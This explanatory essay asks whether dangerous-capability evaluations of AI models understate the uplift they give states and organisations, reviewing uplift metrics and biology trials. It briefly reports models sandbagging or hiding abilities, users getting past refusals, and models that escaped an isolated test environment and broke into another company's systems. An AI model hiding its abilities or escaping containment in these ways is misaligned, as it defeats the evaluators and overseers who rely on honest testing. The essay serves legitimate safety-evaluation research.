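# Do dangerous-capability evaluations understate what AI gives states and large organisations?

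## What is uplift, and how do evaluators measure it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new model, and some governments have set up institutes that run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), calls them a key component of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

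The models in question are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Evaluators want to know how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, and they call this improvement *uplift*. A model that can recite a microbiology textbook gives little uplift to someone who already owns the textbook.

### Difference and ratio

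Suppose 100 people attempt a task with only a search engine, and 5 finish it. Another 100 similar people also get a model, and 15 finish. The uplift is 10 percentage points by subtraction, or a factor of 3 by division. Among skilled people, suppose 60 in 100 finish without the model and 80 in 100 finish with it. Their uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.33. The model therefore helped the skilled people more if uplift is measured by subtraction, but less if it is measured by division.

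Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is their performance without it. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks that they score in different ways. If nobody manages the task unaided, H is zero and U goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning sign, because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do at all.

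U cannot be large when people often succeed unaided, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and so U cannot exceed 1/H. If people succeed 60% of the time unaided, U is at most 1.67, however good the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher, but a group that succeeds more than 20% of the time unaided cannot reach it.

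*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference instead. In the trial, run for Amazon, 527 people with little relevant training drew up attack plans on paper. The researchers called uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an old one. In the example above, the skilled and the unskilled group would both meet the 10% threshold.

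With either formula, measured uplift depends as much on the comparison group as on the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure would presumably be lower if the comparison group had last year's model or help from a colleague with a doctorate. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies. They found that some comparison groups get a plain web search, while others get human experts or rival software. One interviewee expected a good deal of cheating in comparison groups, because anyone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial can't easily get the drug. If the model helps, such cheating shrinks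 the measured uplift.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues also shows why measuring uplift requires a comparison. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, with the radiological and nuclear figures in between. All four areas passed the study's bar for expert-level help, but the model gave material uplift over a search engine only in the radiological area.

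### Benchmarks, red teams, tabletops and trials

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer usually scores. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for a human trial large enough to be worth running. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which makes it well suited to comparing models. But answers that leak into the training data can inflate a score, and a poor set-up can lower it. A benchmark also tests the model on its own, so a high score doesn't show that a person could get the same ability out of the model and use it at a laboratory bench. For that reason, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real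 biological laboratory* (2025) notes that the barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill, not knowledge.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question the model freely, following up on promising answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, stressed this back-and-forth in a 2024 issue brief, and said red-teaming was useful for finding risks that nobody had thought of. One success proves that the model can give that piece of help. But red-teaming seldom includes a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it or could have found it by searching the web. The grading is not always independent either. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used expert panels in its June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5, and describes the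 feasibility scores for the panels' most catastrophic scenarios as self-graded.

In a tabletop exercise, a team works through a realistic problem on paper and outside experts grade its plan. To evaluate Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. A harmless task like this can stand in for a harmful one, and a biologist working with an AI specialist resembles an organisation much more than a lone student does. However, all six pairs had the model, so the estimate of how much time it saved them relies on graders' judgement of how long the work would have taken without it.

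(Policy researchers use the word "exercise" for something else. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, took 119 officials, analysts and experts through a fictional pandemic that began with an AI-generated virus. Games like that probe how a government would respond, and they measure nothing about a model.)

Randomised trials measure uplift most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that the groups should differ in nothing else, and then compare the results. SecureBio ranks a large randomised trial above all other evidence short of a real attack or a near miss, but few trials are large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. In one of Anthropic's chemistry trials of Mythos 5, seven chemists had the model and three had only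 the internet, so one poor performance in the comparison group could change the result.

Trials are also slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the data are in. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals. They have to narrow the task to one route out of many, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't show whether the model helps with the others. SecureBio worries that people will take a null result to mean there is no risk, when they should conclude that the trial's design can't detect the risk.

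*NTI's AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project outline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that none of these methods measures biological risk itself. Measuring that risk also requires knowing who the attacker is and which step was holding them back.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

When developers judge a model safe enough, they often rely on what it failed to do. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, concluded that Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons rested mostly on failures observed in red-teaming.

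A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a clumsy prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and nobody has a method for telling when it is complete. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but clear example. On a test of exploiting one type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5% of the time. After other researchers built new software around the same model, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

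Testers try some set of methods and record the best score. The best score over all possible methods must be at least as high, and it may be far higher, so a test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability on that task. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited the ability. Even a single setting can matter. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a choice that reports do not always mention.

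A model may also fail a test because it refuses the task. To reduce this problem, developers test a *helpful-only* model, a version without the usual training to turn down harmful requests. Otherwise an evaluator might mistake unwillingness for inability and underestimate what the model could do for someone who gets past its refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of doing so autonomously, while the fully trained model refused, so only the first result measures ability. Helpful-only testing only partly solves the problem. Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only Mythos 5 sometimes leaned towards refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions.

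A model might also hide an ability on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a proof that a model hiding an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. A safety argument based only on behaviour therefore has to assume that the model is cooperating.

Failed tests still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than the attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Evaluators have some advantages here, such as helpful-only versions of the model and the option of training it further. These advantages are probably enough if the attackers are amateurs, but may not be if the attacker is a state with its own specialists.

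A lower bound on a model's ability is not a lower bound on anyone's uplift, which is the difference or ratio between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it. A state might draw far more out of a model than any tester did and still gain little, because it could already do the job. Barnett and Thiergart add that where a model does not significantly exceed human abilities, a sophisticated actor may find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to spend heavily on eliciting the model. This is the best reason to doubt that under-elicitation settles whether evaluations understate what AI gives such actors.

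### Gains that do not come from the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways a user can get more out of a model that has not itself improved. *Inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model runs, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. This allowed Qwen3-4B, a small, freely available model, to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Systems gain* comes from what people build around or add to the model, including tools, teams of cooperating copies and extra training for a narrow purpose. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw in 2024. *Asset gain* comes from restricted assets that the developer and the testers do not have,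 such as classified data, government-held expertise or specialised hardware.

Some of these gains are more exclusive than others. Anyone with money can buy computing power, and anyone can use a good method for building the surrounding software once it is published. Restricted assets, which only a few actors hold, most clearly separate a state from a hobbyist. They are also the hardest to study and have the least public evidence about them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain is very hard to estimate from outside.

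Critics reply that the underlying model still limits what any of this can achieve, and that the impressive demonstrations mostly used the best models available. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that more actors will become able to do dangerous things even if that limit stays the same. This is a fair point about weak actors catching up, but it does not show that strong ones pull further ahead. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask a question that is more useful here: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?"

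The best-known human trials measured uplift for one kind of actor. They were context-poor, meaning that participants got a general-purpose model but no private data, custom software, specialist colleagues or established way of working with it. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with more than basic training, reasoning that such people could already plan an attack and that most safety policies focus on whom a model would newly enable. The design is sensible for that question, and the result holds for those participants, using that model on those tasks, compared with a search engine.

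The trial tested novices, and its comparison group had the web, whereas a state has experts and its own laboratories and archives. A state can also hire engineers to build the software, pay for the computing and spend years on the work. Some of these advantages increase what the model can do, and others increase what the state could do without it. Which effect is larger, and would today's tests detect it?

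## Why would the same model help a novice and a state by different amounts?

A cyberattack or a weapons project takes several steps, and failure at any step ends it. The chance of finishing is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose a novice and a state team each attempt a project with three steps (design, production and use). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

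| | Design | Production | Use | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| State team | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.216 |

If both of them now use an AI model that doubles the chance of a working design, the novice's chance of finishing rises to 0.002 and the state's to 0.432. The uplift as a ratio is 2 in both cases, but as a difference it is 0.001 for the novice and 0.216 for the state. A working design leads to success only if production and use also succeed, which happens one time in 100 for the novice and 72 times in 100 for the state. Each percentage point that the model adds at the design step therefore raises the state's chance of finishing by 72 times as much as the novice's.

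*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a ladder to make a similar point. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, staff, materials or legal authority, and AI adds others. A model may explain uranium enrichment to anybody, but it doesn't supply centrifuges, so the explanation is useful mainly to someone who has them or can build them. In the chain, lacking centrifuges gives one step a probability of zero, so the probability of completing the whole chain stays at zero however much the other steps improve.

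### The ceiling

A state may already employ people who can do the design. Suppose its chance of success at that step is 0.95 instead of 0.30. Its chance of finishing is then 0.684 without the model, and even a perfect design step would raise that only to 0.72. The gain is at most 0.036, a sixth of the gain in the first example, and the state's chance of finishing rises by a factor of at most about 1.05. This is a serious objection to the idea that evaluations miss a large benefit to states.

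Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect that states may get less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline. But they argue that modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. They give no measurements for this. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a perfect design step would raise the novice's chance of success by only 0.009, a quarter of the state's gain. Still, a government is unlikely to change its plans because its chance of success rises from 68% to 72%.

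A state also has time for repeated attempts, which brings its chance of success closer to 100% even without a model. If each try at the design has a 0.30 chance of working, independently of the others, a team with time for ten tries will get a working design 97% of the time. A model that doubles the chance per try would then add less than three percentage points to the chance of eventual success at that step, but it would halve the average number of tries needed, from 3.3 to 1.7. Chan and colleagues similarly think that specialists in general are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new competence. A test that records only whether people finish would miss most of that benefit.

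How close a state is to the ceiling depends on the project. For a known weapon, its specialists have probably done similar work before or can read how others did it, so the objection mostly holds. For a novel weapon, nobody has done the design step, and the state's own chance of success may be 0.30 or lower. The supply of experts matters too. A country with 1,000 suitable scientists may have little use for an artificial one, whereas a country with five may find that having too few scientists is delaying the project. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog arguing that AI may lower technical barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientific personnel, industrial capacity or civilian nuclear infrastructure.

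A state near the ceiling can also attempt something harder. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) separate three kinds of uplift in cyberattacks: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. If hackers already succeed 95% of the time against ordinary companies, a model can barely raise that rate. The same hackers might succeed only 30% of the time against a well-defended power grid, so a model could help them more there.

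Novelty does not guarantee a large gain, though. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step in developing a truly new, self-spreading biological agent is vastly harder than the rest. In his view, only a highly resourced programme could get past it, and neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. His argument is theoretical because empirical data are lacking. If he is right, even a state might have a chance of only 0.01 at that step. With chances of 0.30 and 0.90 at the other two, its chance of completing all three would be 0.27%, and doubling its chance at the design step would add only 0.27 percentage points.

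### Many novices, few states

There are far more novices than states. With the figures in the table, 216 novices making one attempt each produce as many successes, on average, as one state team. If 2,000 novices and five states try, doubling the chance of success at the design step adds an average of 2 successes among the novices and about 1.1 among the states. If the states already have a 0.95 chance of success at that step, improving it adds at most 0.18 successes across all five.

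These are counts of attempts, however, and very few people want to commit mass murder. If one person in a million would try, 2,000 attempts would require a population of two billion. There are also few governments that might try, and they have to consider retaliation.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, worked out a general version of this calculation for biological attacks. They assumed that power follows a power-law distribution, with many weak actors and very few strong ones. In their model, an attack takes a series of steps, and an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which starts low, climbs steeply and then flattens at a ceiling. They found that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly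 overtake strong ones as the more likely source.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, has 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. A weak actor passes each step 20% of the time and a strong one 90%. Over five steps, the weak actors together produce 0.32 successes on average and the strong one produces 0.59. If a model did one of those steps reliably for anybody, four would remain, and the averages would be 1.6 and 0.66. Most of the danger would then come from the weak actors instead of the strong one. This is a good argument for testing novices, but it depends on which step the model takes over, because Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit.

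Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put estimates into a similar chain for lone attackers, using historical cases, forecasts and interviews with experts. He assumes that 20% of the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, and that 1% of the roughly 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could. He then imagines a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and planning, and that raises these shares to 40% and 11%. The share doubles among doctorate holders, which adds 30,000 capable people, and grows elevenfold among those with bachelor's degrees, which adds 2 million.

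Righetti thinks a capable doctorate holder is ten times as likely to try as a capable graduate if neither has the AI, and five times as likely if both do. Multiplying his figures gives fewer attempts by graduates than by doctorate holders without the AI, but about seven times as many with it, before allowing for plots that the authorities stop. He estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to 1.0%. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. He leaves out misuse by states, which he says needs a separate analysis.

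A state may do far more damage than a novice with each successful attack, so counting successes doesn't show which group matters more. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack: the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the harm from each success. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Their estimates are tentative. Nine human experts covered one scenario, language models imitating experts supplied estimates at scale, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and any comparison of novices with states depends heavily on those quantities.

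### Between the amateur and the state

Most attackers are somewhere between a novice and a state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how attackers might steal AI models, defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
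| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but better access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
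| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The levels describe operations, so one country can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they prioritise most. The budgets probably understate a state's advantage, because a state that has already built its tools pays much less to use them again.

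The scale comes from cybersecurity, and a biological version would also have to account for laboratories and materials. Even within cybersecurity, resources matter less for some steps than for others. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues applied the scale to the theft of technical know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Their experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, mainly because those methods exploit the victim's mistakes.

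Human trials cover very little of this range. Each pair in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise had a total of 32 working hours. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years, or roughly 200,000 working hours, and an OC5 operation takes more than ten times that. The evidence is also weakest for the most capable attackers. RAND's experts agreed much less closely about what attackers could do at the top two levels than at the first three. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

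### Do experts gain dangerous ability before novices do?

Some writers on biosecurity object that a trial that waits for novices to succeed would reveal the danger late. An expert knows what to ask, can often tell when an answer is wrong, and may need help with only one step, while a novice needs help with all of them. By the time a model can take a novice through a whole project, it will therefore have been good enough to help experts for some time.

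The chain supports this argument. Suppose a trained biologist has a 10%, 80% and 80% chance of success at the three steps, or 6.4% overall, and a model raises everyone's chance at the design step to 50%. The biologist now finishes 32% of the time and the novice 0.5%. In a trial with 75 novices in each group, the most likely result is that nobody finishes in either group, in which case the researchers find no uplift.

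But researchers could fix much of this without recruiting experts. If they let every novice attempt every step and scored the steps separately, seven or eight of the 75 would complete the design without the model and 37 or 38 would complete it with the model, a difference that would be hard to miss. In this example, the warning comes late because the trial counts only finished projects.

Separate scoring would help less if experts get better answers from the same model. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The timing argument fits these people best and complete experts badly, because someone who could already finish the project gains no new ability for a trial to detect.

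It is also unclear how far ahead of novices experts would be. Their lead depends on the user contributing something the model can't, and in cybersecurity that contribution is shrinking. CSIS describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models did much of this autonomously. An amateur who could direct such a model would have much of what an expert has. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so experts should keep their lead longer, but the few small tests with experts can't show whether that means months or years.

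## What did the best-known uplift trials test?

The best-known uplift trials all tested biology. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and both asked people to plan on paper. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States (December 2025) and Active Site, a research nonprofit (February 2026), ran theirs in a laboratory. None of the four found a statistically significant benefit from the model on its main measure. How widely that finding applies depends on who took part, what they had to work with, and how small a benefit the researchers could have detected.

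### Planning on paper

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 12 teams of three to play non-state attackers and plan a biological attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction helping its political allies, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

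Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that does well on one and very badly on the other. The plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 64% of the time. None of the plans reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

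Teams' scores varied a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The four teams without a model scored between 2.99 and 4.32, and the lowest-scoring one used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, so they would probably have missed a benefit of half a point.

Both models also had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. A team with the first model reported that it "just saves time", which an organisation might value, but the graders scored only the quality of the plans.

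RAND added three teams to see how people's backgrounds mattered. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it got the highest score, 5.24. This is weak evidence that AI specialists can get much more out of a model, because, according to the chat logs, the team succeeded mainly by reading academic papers carefully. The graders also didn't discuss its plan together, as they did with the others, and those discussions lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

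OpenAI's trial, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had more participants and gave them less time. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students each completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4, without web browsing or data-analysis tools. Each participant worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody's answers would combine into a usable plan.

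Graders who did not know which answers came from GPT-4 users scored them for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Access to the model raised the average by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, though OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only test. GPT-4 did not save either group any time. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. It also warned that the usual statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

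The biologists gained more than the students, but the trial can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of having an unrestricted model. OpenAI gave them a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get past its refusals. On the other hand, about half the students used language models every day and very few of the biologists did, which should have favoured the students.

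The five-hour limit probably mattered little for these tasks, because 98 of the 100 participants finished and the median time was about three hours. A longer, more open-ended project might still have given them more chances to use the model well. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND result nor OpenAI's should count as conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides for designing later studies.

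### From paper to the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that Los Alamos ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

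Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other had made proinsulin. With only five people in each group, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, since the group without ChatGPT failed more often at first.

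The researchers found it more informative to watch how people used the AI. An earlier version of the set-up, with voice and video, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Answers from o1 were better, but some were long enough to slow people down. The researchers kept the volunteers apart because they were modelling a lone attacker, and point out that uplift to groups and institutions also needs study.

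Active Site's trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, was much larger. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

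They then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. A fifth task was to measure how much RNA was present. Staff told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

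Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

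Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, breaks the results down by task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

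The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). People with AI also completed that task about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts.

The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. For completing the core tasks, the pooled estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

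The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These results are not independent, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next. Even so, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which a count of finished projects alone would not have shown.

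### What the novices failed to draw out

Participants' total use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The models could interpret photographs, which might have helped with troubleshooting, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

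Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group also became less likely to believe that AI was helping them. Over the same weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models were most useful when participants needed step-by-step instructions, as for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder, because participants had to get the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific fragments and chemicals. The models often got these wrong. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

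The novices may have prompted the models poorly, or the models may have lacked the necessary information. Novices who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, which suggests that too little use was not the problem there. But use was measured in tokens, which are a poor guide to how well people used a model. The models' instructions for growing cells were also already good enough, so skilled prompting may have mattered less there than in assembling DNA.

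*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Some of the plain factual advice was wrong, although many people had assumed that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones.

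This is evidence against one version of the understatement thesis, that the models had a large ability the trial did not measure because its novices were not trained well enough to use them. If the 2025 models could not give the right answer, better-trained novices could not have got it from them. An organisation could still have done better with the same models, because a molecular biologist would have recognised many of the mistakes and specialist software could have caught others. A result that depended on 2025 models being wrong is also out of date for anyone using a 2026 model.

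### Forecasters and benchmarks pointed higher

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

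| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster therefore expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists overestimated the novices' success rate the most, but the ratio between their forecasts with and without AI was only 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that the researchers later estimated for the core tasks.

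Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Learning the trial's result lowered the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold difference in success rates, 25% with AI and 5% without, the estimate should be 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

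Benchmarks had also suggested that AI would help more. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post Luca Righetti wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Righetti helped run the Active Site trial, and he thinks its result points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

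Benchmarks, the most common kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, overstated how useful AI was to novices in this trial, so evaluations do not always understate the danger. Chan and colleagues contrast the trial with the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found in novices working on computer-based tasks, and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

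But the benchmarks may be a better guide to what experts would gain than to what novices would. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a trained biologist would know enough to ask them, but a novice may not. The Active Site researchers suggest this as one reason their result differs from reports that AI systems speed up trained scientists' work. If they are right, the same benchmark score could overstate what a novice gains but be roughly right for a biologist. The trial had no biologists, so it can't confirm this.

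### What the participants had and lacked

Each study gave its participants some of the advantages of a large organisation and withheld others.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Los Alamos pilot | Active Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Usually one member with biology experience | Doctorates in biology, or students | No laboratory experience | At most two weeks in a relevant laboratory |
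| Colleagues | Teams of three | None | None, but specialists helped people who got stuck | None |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to five hours | Three days' work, two attempts | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Tools | Chat window and internet | GPT-4 without browsing or data analysis; internet | ChatGPT o1 and internet; equipped laboratory | Leading chatbots and internet; equipped laboratory |
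| Private data | None | None | None | None |
| AI training | Two-page guide; usually one experienced member | Short training with time to practise | No formal course reported; help with prompts if stuck | Four hours |

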